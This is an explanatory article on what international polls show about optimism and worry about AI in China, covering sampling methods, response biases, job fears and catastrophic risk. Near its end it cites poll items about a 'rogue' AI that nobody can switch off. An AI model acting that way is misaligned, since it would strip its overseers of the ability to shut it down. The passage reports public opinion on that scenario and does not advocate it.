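# What cross-national polls show about the Chinese public's optimism and worry about AI

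## Which international polls have asked people in China about AI?

People in mainland China usually appear near the optimistic end of international comparisons of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI). Those comparisons rest largely on three survey series. Ipsos, a market research company founded in France, runs one. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, funds another, the World Risk Poll, and the American polling company Gallup conducts the interviews. The third is a pair of studies on trust in AI by the researcher Nicole Gillespie and her team, with the professional services firm KPMG.

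None of the three poll series includes a question about human extinction. Readers often conclude that the figures describe the Chinese public as a whole, and that such an optimistic public must have little concern about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Both conclusions depend on who answered and what the pollsters asked.

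| Series | Run by | Fieldwork | Countries | Chinese sample | Method in China | Key question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI surveys | Ipsos | Nov–Dec 2021; Apr–May 2024; 2026 | 28 to 32 | about 1,000 each time | online panel | Do AI products have more benefits than drawbacks? Do they make you nervous, or excited? |
| World Risk Poll 2019 | Gallup, for Lloyd's Register Foundation | Aug–Oct 2019 (China) | 142 | 3,709 | face to face | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people here? |
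| World Risk Poll 2021 | Gallup, for Lloyd's Register Foundation | Sep–Dec 2021 (China) | 121 | 3,500 | mobile phone | same |
| Trust study 2023 | Gillespie's team and KPMG | Sep–Oct 2022 | 17 | just over 1,000 | online | trust in AI and acceptance of it |
| Trust study 2025 | Gillespie's team and KPMG | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 47 | about 1,030 (average per country) | online | same |

### What the pollsters asked

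Ipsos asks respondents how far they agree with a list of statements. The benefits question is the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The nervousness question is "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and the excitement question replaces "nervous" with "excited". In the first wave (a wave is one round of a survey that is repeated with the same questions), a definition of AI came before the statements. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines AI as computers and robots "doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". The first wave didn't include the excitement question, which Ipsos added in 2023.

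All three statements are about products and services, and none refers to the distant future or to society at large. Someone answering them may well have a translation app or a shopping site in mind. The statements are also separate, so one person can agree both that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and that it makes them nervous.

The World Risk Poll's help-or-harm question, as printed in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), first introduces "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", then asks whether AI will "mostly HELP or mostly HARM" people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. This is closer to a question about society, but it allows only one answer. Respondents who expect both large benefits and serious dangers have to weigh them against each other, and if they answer "help", the result doesn't show the dangers they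 expect. Gallup also records people who answer "neither", have no opinion or do not know. The foundation warns that people's understanding of AI may vary widely and that its broad definition leaves room for many interpretations.

To make clear what respondents were judging, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, gave everyone a definition of AI adapted from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They then randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. Each person read a description of that subject and answered questions about it. This made the sample for each subject smaller. An average country had about 1,030 respondents, so an even split would mean roughly 260 people per subject.

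The three series measure different attitudes toward AI rather than a single level of optimism. A Chinese respondent could like AI products and expect AI to help the country on balance, but still distrust a hiring algorithm.

### When they asked, and the missing Chinese waves

Ipsos has run its AI survey five times, and the published results include mainland China in three waves, those of 2022, 2024 and 2026. The first wave is usually dated 2022 because its results came out that January, but the fieldwork ran from 19 November to 3 December 2021. There is no Chinese result for 2023. Ipsos (2024) prints each country's 2023 figure beside its new one, and China's 2023 entry is "N/A". Fieldwork for the 2024 wave ran from 19 April to 3 May.

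Ipsos's published report for 2025 leaves China out, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly compendium of AI data from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, includes Chinese figures for that year. According to a footnote, Ipsos supplied them, and they may not appear in the company's own reports. The wave as a whole ran from 21 March to 4 April 2025 and reached 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The footnote does not give the size or make-up of the Chinese sample, so China's 2025 figures deserve a little less weight than those in the published waves.

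The missing year matters because nearly all of the change in opinion came in the one interval that the Chinese data do not cover. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and agreement with the nervousness question rose by 12 points between the 2022 and 2023 waves. Ipsos found a rise in every country that it could compare across the two waves. The country average, which is the mean of the national results, not adjusted for population, then changed little, from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2024.

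The Ipsos series has one reading for China from about a year before ChatGPT and another from almost a year and a half after it, which is too few to show how opinion changed in between. Nervousness in China may have jumped in early 2023, as it did elsewhere, risen slowly, or risen sharply and then partly fallen back by the spring of 2024.

Of the other poll series, the trust studies come closest to showing how opinion in China changed after ChatGPT's release. According to the trade publication DigiconAsia, the first study surveyed 17,193 people in 17 countries in September and October 2022, with between 1,001 and 1,021 respondents in each country. China was included, so its "before" reading dates from only weeks before the release, much closer than Ipsos's. The second study provided the "after" reading two years later. Gillespie and colleagues note that the two samples are independent, so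 the comparison can show a general trend but not how any individual's view changed.

The World Risk Poll doesn't help on this point because both of its known Chinese readings are older. People in China answered its help-or-harm question about AI in 2019 and 2021. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020) analyses the 2019 answers and reports a separate figure for China. Gallup dropped some questions in mainland China in 2021, but not the one about AI (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2022). The dropped questions included one on the greatest risk to people's safety in daily life and one on whether they felt safer than five years before, which the pollsters judged too sensitive although respondents had answered it in 2019.

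It is harder to establish whether Gallup asked anyone the question after 2021. The poll had further waves in 2023 and 2025. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) mentions AI as a subject added in earlier waves, and the priorities it lists for 2025 are beliefs about climate change, extreme weather and disaster warnings. That suggests AI had become a lower priority, but it does not prove that the question was dropped. Even if Gallup did repeat it, the results would be hard to compare with the earlier Chinese ones, because by then Gallup had changed how it finds respondents in China.

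### Who answered

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected. For its 2019 fieldwork in China, for example, Gallup first picked areas at random. Within each area, an interviewer started at an address chosen in advance by a supervisor, turned right and knocked at the third household. Once someone there agreed to take part, the interviewer listed everyone in the household aged 15 or over, and a computer picked one of them. If that person refused, the interviewer had to move on to another household rather than interview a relative.

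Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) reports 3,709 interviews in China between 14 August and 23 October 2019. Gallup left out Xinjiang and Tibet, which together hold about 5% of the population, and surveyed Hong Kong separately.

Because of the pandemic, Gallup switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews in China in 2021. It interviewed 3,500 people by mobile phone between 26 September and 16 December, leaving out only Tibet. This was still a probability sample, but a less precise one. Telephone samples can over-represent one sex or age group, so interviewers in China asked for the oldest man or the youngest woman, and Gallup weighted the answers to match the census. The more unequal the weights, the less precise the results. Dividing the sample size by the design effect, a measure of this loss, gives the size of a simple random sample with the same precision. The design effect for China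 was 1.42 in 2019 and 2.40 in 2021. The 3,709 face-to-face interviews in 2019 were therefore equivalent to a simple random sample of about 2,600, and the 3,500 telephone interviews in 2021 to one of only about 1,460. The margin of error grew from 1.9 to 2.6 points.

The main weakness of this method is that many people refuse to take part. Gallup does not publish response rates by country, but the median for Eastern Asia in 2021 was 5.5%. Random selection does not correct for any differences between the people who respond and those who refuse.

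An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet. The pollster draws a sample from the pool to match census quotas, such as the share of women or of people over 50. Anyone who has not signed up cannot be selected. Weighting can correct the proportion of 60-year-olds, but those on the panel go online and like answering surveys, and other 60-year-olds may think differently.

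In both its 2022 and 2024 reports, Ipsos describes its Chinese sample as "more urban, more educated, and/or more affluent than the general population" and advises readers to treat the results as the views of the more "connected" segment. The sample also includes no one over 74. Ipsos considers its samples representative of all adults under 75 in the United States, Germany, Japan and most of the other rich countries in the survey. A ranking with China at the top and the United States near the bottom therefore compares the more connected segment of China's population with roughly the whole adult population of the United States.

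Ipsos states a precision of plus or minus 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000. This reflects chance variation in which panel members took part, but does not account for how they may differ from people outside the panel.

Gillespie's team also surveyed people online and describes its sampling as representative. The 2025 study reports that people over 65 were slightly underrepresented in eight countries and that respondents in three countries were more urban than the population. Its summary does not name those countries, so China may be among them. Stanford HAI cautions that online surveys of this kind can overrepresent younger, urban and educated people in emerging economies, but it also reports the team's finding that differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. This is somewhat reassuring, though controlling for education cannot add people who never go online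 to the sample.

Gallup has also moved to online panels in China. In 2023 and 2025 it used commercial panels with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Of the 140 countries and territories in the 2025 World Risk Poll, China was the only one Gallup surveyed this way, and Lloyd's Register Foundation asks readers to keep the difference in mind when interpreting Chinese results. As far as the published results of the three series show, a probability sample of people in China last answered a question about AI in autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, and all the newer Chinese figures come from online respondents.

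Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, did not survey people in China for *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries in 2025. The survey avoided opt-in panels, using telephone calls, home visits and panels that Pew or its partners recruited at random. It asked people in the 25 countries whether they trust China to regulate AI. The 21-country poll that Ipsos (2026) carried out for Google in the autumn of 2025 also had no Chinese respondents.

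In a larger survey now under way, Gallup and Microsoft are asking people in more than 140 countries in 2026 about their awareness of AI, their use of it and their attitudes toward it. Lau and Nugroho describe the new questions in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. If the survey includes China and Gallup uses the same method there as in 2023 and 2025, the Chinese responses will again come from an opt-in web panel.

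## How optimistic are Chinese respondents, and could the samples explain it?

In 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed with the benefits question, against a country average of 52% and 35% in the United States. Agreement in China rose to 83% in 2024. In 2026 it was 85%, against a country average of 55% and 38% in the United States (Ipsos, 2026). Stanford HAI puts China's increase between 2022 and 2025 at 9 points, which implies about 87% for 2025. With about 1,000 respondents each time, chance would not normally produce the rise from 2022 to 2024, but it could produce the difference between 2024 and 2026. Agreement also grew between 2022 and 2025 in Germany (by 12 points) and France (by 10), from much lower starting points.

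China narrowly ranked first on this question in both 2022 and 2024. It led Saudi Arabia by 2 points in 2022 and Indonesia by 3 points in 2024, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The gap of 40-odd points between China and the United States is too large for chance to explain.

Chinese respondents were similarly positive on other Ipsos questions. In 2024, 80% said AI excited them, compared with a country average of 53%, and in 2026 the figure was 83%. In the 2026 wave, 77% in China expected AI to improve the national economy, compared with 65% in India, while in Australia and New Zealand more people expected damage than improvement. Trust is also high, though less so. In 2024, two thirds of Chinese respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with a country average of 47%, and 76% trusted AI not to discriminate, compared with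 54%.

Gillespie and colleagues (2025) found that 68% of people in China were willing to trust AI and 92% accepted or approved of it, so at least 24% accepted AI without being willing to trust it. Only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 89% expected AI to bring a range of benefits, and 69% thought current safeguards were sufficient.

The World Risk Poll found less optimism. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) reports that 59% of Chinese respondents in 2019 expected AI to mostly help people in their country and 9% expected it to mostly harm them. The harm figure was the lowest of all 142 countries, according to Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*. About 32% chose neither side. The paper breaks this group down only for East Asia as a whole, where 12% answered "neither" and 18%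 did not know. Most people in the region live in China, so the Chinese split was probably similar.

In 2021, 56% in China said "help" and 13% said "harm". Another 28% had no opinion or did not know, which leaves about 3% for "neither". The drop in "help" is small enough to be chance. The rise in "harm" is probably not chance, but Gallup switched from face-to-face to mobile phone interviews between the two polls, and people may answer differently on the phone. Lloyd's Register Foundation ranked China fifth in the world by the margin of "help" over "harm", behind South Korea, Japan, Finland and Sweden.

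### Are the samples too educated and too well off?

Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and such people tend to view AI more favorably. In the 2022 wave, averaged across countries, 59% of highly educated respondents agreed on the benefits question, compared with 45% of the least educated. As a rough check, subtracting this entire 14-point gap from the Chinese result leaves 64%, still 12 points above the country average.

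In some ways this check overcorrects for China's sample. It assumes that everyone in the sample is highly educated and everyone in the country has little education, which must overstate the real difference. It also doesn't adjust the country average, although Ipsos gives the same warning about urban, educated or affluent respondents for 11 of the other 27 countries, whose figures are probably too high as well.

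The check is lenient in other ways. It assumes that education divides opinion in China about as much as it does elsewhere, and that education accounts for whatever makes the sample unrepresentative. High earners were also 7 points more favourable than low earners. Subtracting that gap too gives 57%, although this double-counts some of the difference, since educated people tend to earn more. The harder problem is still that no breakdown of panel members can show the views of people who would never join a panel. The sample would have to overstate agreement by 26 points to erase China's lead over the average.

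Comparing China only with countries that have the same kind of sample shrinks its 2022 lead on the benefits question from 26 points to 14. The other 11 countries with the warning, among them India, Brazil, Mexico and Turkey, averaged 64%, while the 16 without it averaged less than 43%. Sampling may not explain all of that reduction, because most of the 11 are emerging economies whose people may really be more hopeful about technology. But a headline comparing China with the United States mixes any effect of sampling with any real difference in opinion.

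The trust studies offer some evidence that the difference is real. The differences Gillespie's team found between countries remain after controlling for age and education. This is a better test than subtracting an average gap because it compares people of similar age and schooling across countries, though only among those who answer surveys online.

The World Risk Poll is the best test available because it used probability samples in China and reached people who are not online. Its second wave and Ipsos's first both took place in the second half of 2021 in most of the countries below (all figures are percentages).

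| Country | Ipsos: more benefits than drawbacks | World Risk Poll: mostly help | World Risk Poll: mostly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78 | 56 | 13 |
| South Korea | 62 | 70 | 15 |
| Japan | 42 | 62 | 13 |
| Sweden | 40 | 58 | 14 |
| Germany | 37 | 59 | 20 |
| United States | 35 | 32 | 34 |

China is still far more optimistic than the United States in the World Risk Poll, although its lead on the favourable answer is 24 points, compared with 43 in the Ipsos survey. Its lead over the other rich countries in the table disappears. For example, China was 41 points ahead of Germany in the Ipsos survey but 3 points behind in the World Risk Poll.

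The wording must explain part of the difference. Even in Germany, where Ipsos's sample is broadly representative, respondents were 22 points more favourable when Gallup asked about AI's effect on people in their country over 20 years than when Ipsos asked about products and services. Someone can find voice assistants more trouble than they are worth and still expect AI to help Germany over two decades. In China, the favourable share was 22 points lower in Gallup's poll than in Ipsos's. If the wording had affected both countries alike, the Chinese figure would have risen too. Something else lowered it, and Gallup's broader sample is an obvious candidate.

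Lack of internet access alone probably explains little of the drop. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access said AI would mostly help, compared with 28% of those without it. If a third of Chinese adults had been offline and the same gap applied, leaving them out would have raised the national figure by only about 5 points. The selective membership of online panels and the large share of people in China with no view may each matter more. In the World Risk Poll, 28% had no opinion or did not know, whereas in the 2024 Ipsos survey only 6% of Chinese respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so people may have formed opinions in the meantime, but panel members are also more likely to have had opinions already.

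To reduce this problem in its recent Chinese web surveys, Gallup uses its earlier surveys of China to estimate which kinds of people are likely to be in an online panel and weights the answers accordingly, as Lloyd's Register Foundation explains. If applied to a question about AI, this weighting would be a much better correction than subtracting an education gap, but it still couldn't account for differences of opinion unrelated to anything Gallup measures.

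Sampling probably explains only some of the optimism found in China. Ipsos's figures are probably too high as estimates for the whole country, and its ranking exaggerates the gap between China and countries such as Germany and Japan. But a panel of enthusiasts can't explain Gallup's result, which came from a probability sample. Gallup found that more than four times as many people in China expected AI to help as expected it to harm.

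### Would respondents agree with anything?

The agree-or-disagree format of Ipsos's questions is another weakness, because some respondents tend to agree with any statement. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. If it is more common in China than in the United States, it explains part of the gap between the two countries.

The 2026 wave hints that some Chinese respondents may tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. In China, 79% agreed that they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, and 52% agreed that they trust AI tools and so do not check their work. At least 31% must therefore have agreed with both (79 + 52 − 100). It is odd for so many people to give both answers, though the two don't quite contradict each other, since a person might let a chatbot draft an email unchecked but distrust it on medicine.

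Yes-saying can't explain the answers to the nervousness question, however, because people who agree with everything would also have agreed that AI products make them nervous. In 2026, 58% of Chinese respondents disagreed with that statement. In 2024, 59% did, the highest share among the 32 countries in that wave.

The 2024 answers also limit how much consistent yes-sayers could have inflated the Chinese figure. Only 34% agreed that AI products make them nervous, so at most 34% of the sample could be people who agree with every statement. If all of that 34% are removed, the 83% who agreed with the benefits question falls to at least 49% of the original sample, which is at least 74% of the remaining respondents. That is still well above the uncorrected country average of 55%. The calculation doesn't cover people who lean towards "agree" only when they are unsure, and they may well have added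 some points to the Chinese figure.

The World Risk Poll avoids the problem because it asks people to choose between "help" and "harm" rather than agree with a statement. This may be another reason why China's lead over Germany disappears in that poll.

A different habit, a preference for cheerful answers, could affect both surveys. People who want to sound positive would agree that AI has benefits, deny that it makes them nervous and tell Gallup that it will help. In 2019, Chinese respondents reported little worry about several unrelated subjects. Vision of Humanity notes that only 23.3% considered climate change a very serious threat to the country over the next 20 years, a lower share than in all but six other countries. Only 1.5% named violence as the greatest risk to their safety. Few had experienced serious violence or knew someone who had, which would justify much of their calm, but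 they worried even less than the pattern in other countries would predict.

Low concern about AI in China may therefore partly reflect a low level of reported worry in general. But Chinese respondents did not simply give the pleasant answer every time. In the first Ipsos wave, respondents said whether they expected AI to make 13 areas of life better or worse for them and their families. In China, 93% expected better transport and 91% better education, but only 48% expected better employment, 1 point above the country average.

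### Do people hide their doubts?

Respondents in an authoritarian state may also keep critical opinions to themselves. The Chinese government promotes AI heavily, so some people might hesitate to tell a stranger that AI will harm the country.

Pollsters and their local partners do treat some subjects with caution. In 2021, Gallup stopped asking people in mainland China whether they felt safer than five years before, because the question was considered too sensitive. When it was asked there in 2019, 66% had said "more safe" and 6% "less safe", according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. Ipsos's 2026 report has no Chinese results for two items, one on AI in political advertisements and one on AI and national security, and Ipsos doesn't explain why. If the reason was political, someone considered those two subjects risky but saw no difficulty in asking whether AI products make respondents nervous.

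One answer from the 2022 wave does look suspicious. Asked about 13 areas of life, 75% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve "freedom/legal rights", compared with a country average of 37%. That 38-point difference is the largest for any of the areas, and this area is the most political. The next largest difference was 23 points, for personal and family relationships. Self-censorship would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that AI will make courts fairer or legal advice cheaper. Respondents in Saudi Arabia (75%) and India (71%) gave similar answers under very different political systems.

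Researchers can estimate concealment with a list experiment. They show half of the sample, chosen at random, three harmless statements and ask only how many of them each person agrees with. The other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no one has had to reveal their own answer to it. If 85% agree when asked directly, the 25-point difference is an estimate of the share of people who are concealing their view.

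The Chinese AI figures all come from direct questions, so they don't provide an estimate of how many respondents hid their views. It would be unsafe to take an estimate from research on support for the Communist Party and subtract it from the 85% who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Admitting to opposition to the Party could have serious consequences, or people may fear that it could, whereas disliking an AI product is more like disliking a brand of phone. Concealment is therefore probably much smaller on the benefits question than on political support. Among AI topics, it is probably largest for those involving the state, such as surveillance, censorship or the courts. The help-or-harm question lies somewhere in between because it asks about the country's future.

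In the World Risk Poll, anyone who preferred not to criticise AI could say that they had no opinion or did not know, as 28% did in 2021. Even if all of them secretly expected harm, the pessimists would make up 41%, against 56% who said "help". The optimists would be a minority only if some of those who said "help" were also hiding their real view. Fear of the interviewer is a doubtful explanation for the higher Ipsos figures, because respondents fill in that survey online without one. They might still worry that someone could trace their answers.

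## What worries Chinese respondents, and is worry growing?

The share of Chinese respondents who agreed that AI products make them nervous rose from 30% in the first Ipsos wave to 34% in 2024 and 40% in 2026. The average across countries rose from 39% to 50% and then stayed there.

Ipsos states a precision of 3.5 points for a single sample of 1,000. The margin for a change between two such samples is about 1.4 times as wide, or roughly 5 points, because each sample has its own error. The 4-point rise in China between 2022 and 2024 could therefore be chance. The 6-point rise since then probably isn't, and the 10-point rise over the whole period almost certainly isn't.

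The clearest rise in nervousness in China came later than in many other countries. Between 2022 and 2024, nervousness rose from 32% to 49% in France and from 26% to 43% in Italy, while China went from 9 points below the country average to 16 points below. That gap has since narrowed to 10 points. Nervousness in Japan, the only country less nervous than China in 2024, has risen in almost the same way (20%, 25%, 31%), so the recent increase in China may not have a specifically Chinese cause.

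The share of Chinese respondents who say AI products do not make them nervous stayed just under 60% between 2024 and 2026. The share who took neither side fell from 7% to about 2%, while the share who said they were nervous grew. These are net changes. Ipsos interviews different people each time, and some people may have gone from calm to nervous while others went the opposite way.

### Nervous and excited at once

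Excitement did not fall as nervousness rose. In 2026, 83% of respondents were excited and 40% were nervous, so at least 23% of the sample, or more than half of the nervous respondents, must have been both. In 2024, the minimum overlap was 14% of the sample, or about two in five of the nervous respondents.

| Country | Nervous 2024 (%) | Nervous 2026 (%) | Excited 2024 (%) | Excited 2026 (%) | Both, 2026: possible range (%) |
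|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 34 | 40 | 80 | 83 | 23–40 |
| India | 51 | 63 | 63 | 79 | 42–63 |
| Japan | 25 | 31 | 47 | 47 | 0–31 |

People can be both excited and nervous about AI. India is nearly as excited as China but 23 points more nervous, and both feelings grew in India between 2024 and 2026. Low nervousness can accompany enthusiasm, as in China, or relative indifference, as in Japan, which is less nervous than China and much less excited.

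Some of the overlap may come from people who tend to agree with any statement, since it counts those who agreed with both. In their 2025 trust study, Gillespie and colleagues found a similar mixture using a different question format. They asked how strongly people felt each emotion about AI and counted every answer from "moderately" upwards. In China, over 80% felt optimistic and excited, and 43% felt worried. China was one of only three countries, out of 47, where fewer than half of respondents were worried.

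Neither survey shows which feeling is stronger in people who have both. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. Asking the same question in China would show whether people who are both nervous and excited are mostly excited with a few misgivings or feel both about equally.

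### Losing a job in a better job market

In its 2022 wave, before ChatGPT's release, Ipsos asked which areas of life AI would change most. Only 22% of Chinese respondents named employment, compared with an average of 32% across countries, while 47% named transport. Still, Chinese respondents were less hopeful about employment than about any of the other 12 areas.

In 2024, 43% of Chinese respondents in work thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with an average of 36% across the countries surveyed. In 2026 the Chinese figure was 52%. That rise is too large to be due to chance, even though only respondents in work were asked. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), which draws on a separate survey, reports that about half of internet users in China agree that AI might replace their jobs. The share is two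 thirds in India and South Korea. In the United States it is about the same as in China, although Chinese and American respondents differ greatly on whether AI products do more good than harm.

Over the same two years, the share of Chinese respondents who expected AI to improve the job market rose from 44% to 55%. The share who expected AI to make it worse fell from 30% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

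One way to reconcile these answers is that people expect to change jobs. A bookkeeper may think that software will do the bookkeeping by 2031 and also that companies will be hiring for better-paid work by then. Another is that the two answers come from different people. If 52% expect to be replaced and 55% expect a better market, as few as 7% need believe both, and the rest could be winners and losers who see their own prospects correctly. (The calculation is rough, because people without a job didn't answer the first question.)

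The breakdowns by age and education slightly support the first explanation. Averaged across countries in 2024, 46% of Generation Z thought AI would probably replace their job, compared with 26% of baby boomers, and highly educated people expected this slightly more often than others. In the 2022 wave, the young and the highly educated were also the most likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. So the groups that most expect replacement are also keen on AI. This doesn't prove that the same individuals hold both views, or that the pattern applies in China.

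It is also unclear how worried workers are when they say AI is likely to replace their job. In 2024 only 7% of Chinese workers called replacement "very likely", and 36% "somewhat likely". When Ipsos asked workers what AI would do to their job in the next three to five years, 62% in China said it would make the job better, the highest share of any country, and just 6% said worse. At least 37% of Chinese workers therefore thought AI likely to replace their job without saying that it would make the job worse (43 − 6). Some of them may have taken "replace" to mean that AI would do the tedious tasks. Others may have been thinking of the years before AI replaced them when they answered the second question.

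Ipsos could have cleared this up by also asking people what they expect to happen to them after AI replaces their job. Without that question, someone who expects to find better work gives the same answer as someone who expects to be unemployed at 50.

### Which harms people fear, and what they want done

In the trust study, 67% of Chinese respondents were at least moderately concerned about negative outcomes from AI. This was the lowest share in the 47 countries, but the range was narrow, with 79% overall and a high of 87% in Greece. The share who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks varied far more, from 30% in Australia to 74% in Nigeria, with China at 69%. Only 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks were greater, so most of those who were concerned must have thought the benefits at least matched the risks.

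Job loss was the top concern in China, or tied for the top, as it was in Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. In almost every other country, people were most concerned about cybersecurity or losing human contact, for example when a company no longer lets customers speak to a person.

Chinese respondents reported more bad experiences than average despite being the least concerned. Gillespie and colleagues found that 51% in China had experienced or observed negative outcomes, compared with 43% overall, and 62% had come across inaccurate results, compared with 54%. The researchers asked only people who had experience with the kind of AI in question, so the figures describe users rather than the public. Heavier use may explain both findings, because people who use a chatbot every day see more of its mistakes but also learn that most are easy to correct. That familiarity is little guide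 to harms that users have not yet encountered.

In China, 63% of respondents said AI needs regulation, compared with 70% overall. The difference probably has something to do with the rules people believe they already have. In China, 49% were aware of laws or policies on AI, the highest share of any country, compared with 17% overall. Chinese respondents were also more likely than average to consider current safeguards sufficient (69% against 43%). Someone satisfied with existing rules could take a question about whether regulation "is needed" to mean whether more is needed.

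On questions about specific harms, Chinese respondents answered much like respondents overall. In China, 86% wanted laws and other action against AI-generated misinformation, compared with 87% overall. Seventy per cent were unsure whether they could trust what they saw online because AI might have made it, the same as the overall figure.

Across the 17 countries in both the earlier trust study and the later one, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% in 2022 to 62% in 2024, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41%. Support for regulation stayed at 71%. These are averages, so China could have moved differently, but Gillespie and colleagues found no country where concern about the risks had fallen. Concern in China therefore either held steady or grew, which fits the small rise in nervousness in the Ipsos data for nearly the same period.

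### Is the optimism a fear of being left behind?

*China's Last Bus*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, suggests why people might expect AI to take their jobs and still call it beneficial. It starts with the closure and restructuring of Chinese state companies in the late 1990s. Over 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. Many lived in the industrial northeast, where half of the 300,000 industrial workers in Shenyang's Tiexi district were laid off. State employers had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, so these workers lost most of what they had depended on.

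Meanwhile the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. With some people getting rich so quickly, many concluded that those who had lost out were lazy or unskilled. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that whoever misses the current opportunity will never get another. According to the essay, the opportunity was English around 2000, coding in the 2010s, and AI in 2023, when more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses. In 2026 people queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, despite official warnings about its security.

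For someone with this attitude, agreeing that AI has more benefits than drawbacks could mean that AI is coming whatever anyone thinks, and that only a fool would turn it down. They might also be thinking of the country rather than themselves. One economist quoted in the essay compares the 1998 reforms to surgery without which the patient would have died, and a worker who lost their job in those reforms can still agree that the country needed them. The essay concludes that the polls cannot distinguish this resignation from enthusiasm. It accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, noting that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 km of it by 2025.

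The argument fits the answers about jobs well. It also shows what the nervousness question can miss. That question asks whether AI products make people nervous, and someone who fears having to manage without those products could honestly say no.

This explanation is weaker at accounting for why optimism is so high. In the first Ipsos wave, 87% in China agreed that AI products make their life easier, more than in any other country. In the trust study, 82% of Chinese respondents with relevant experience reported benefits from AI, most often greater efficiency. These questions are about people's own lives, so a belief in necessary sacrifice for the nation doesn't explain the answers. The optimism also isn't unique to China. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* notes that in Ipsos polling, every country with a GDP per person below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected more benefits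 than drawbacks. Few of those countries share China's experience of the 1990s. Poland and Hungary did lose many state-industry jobs in that decade, but in 2024 both were below the country average on the benefits question, at 44% and 51%.

Fear of being left behind is also common outside China. Across the 47 countries in the trust study, half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI at work. Many of those countries are far less optimistic than China, so the fear alone doesn't make people favour AI. Real gains probably explain most of the high score on the benefits question, while the last-bus attitude may better explain why people rush to adopt tools they have reason to be wary of. The large share who use AI without always trusting it is consistent with either explanation, because people put up with unreliable tools both when they are convenient and when everyone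 else has them.

The trust study already includes one of the questions needed to test whether fear adds to the optimism. Researchers could check whether Chinese employees who fear being left behind rate AI more favourably than colleagues who have gained as much from it but don't have that fear. If they do, fear is adding to the optimism. A more direct test would ask people whether they would still want to use AI at work if none of their colleagues did, and whether they would prefer AI to spread faster, more slowly or not at all. People who enjoy the gains would keep using AI and welcome more of it, while those who use it mainly to keep up might be relieved if it stopped spreading.

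## Does high optimism mean low concern about catastrophic risk?

The benefits question and the help-or-harm question both measure whether a person's overall judgement of AI is positive or negative, not how likely they think a disaster is. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 95% chance of bringing large benefits and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They can truthfully agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, because they think that is by far the likelier outcome. They may also be badly frightened, because with about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

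Two people who hold the same beliefs about AI, including a 5% chance that it causes extinction, could still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because one of them might think that no benefit justifies that risk. And because Ipsos asks about products and services, a person can like all the AI products now on sale and still fear what companies will build next.

Nervousness about AI doesn't necessarily mean fear of catastrophe either. In Ipsos' *Global Advisor 2024 Predictions* (2023), a late-2023 survey of expectations for the coming year, 69% of Chinese respondents thought it likely that their personal data would leak onto the internet, against an average of 55%, and 70% expected AI to destroy many jobs in China. Worries about privacy or work are enough to make people nervous about AI products, so the rise in Chinese nervousness since 2022 doesn't show that more people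 fear extinction.

None of the three poll series includes a question about extinction or humans losing control of AI. The trust studies come closest, but they cover harms such as cyberattacks, job losses and the loss of human contact. More direct evidence has to come from other surveys, all of which have somewhat weak samples or somewhat loose wording.

### Rogue AI and asteroids

Ipsos does ask about loss of control in its yearly Predictions survey, which is separate from its AI survey. It asks how likely it is that a "rogue" AI that nobody can switch off will cause "significant havoc" in the coming year. In autumn 2023, 48% of Chinese respondents called this likely, compared with 35% of Americans. A year later, the figures were 32% and 34%, according to Ipsos' *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024). The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports that in the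 2022 wave, before ChatGPT came out, respondents in India, Indonesia and China were much more worried than the average of 27%.

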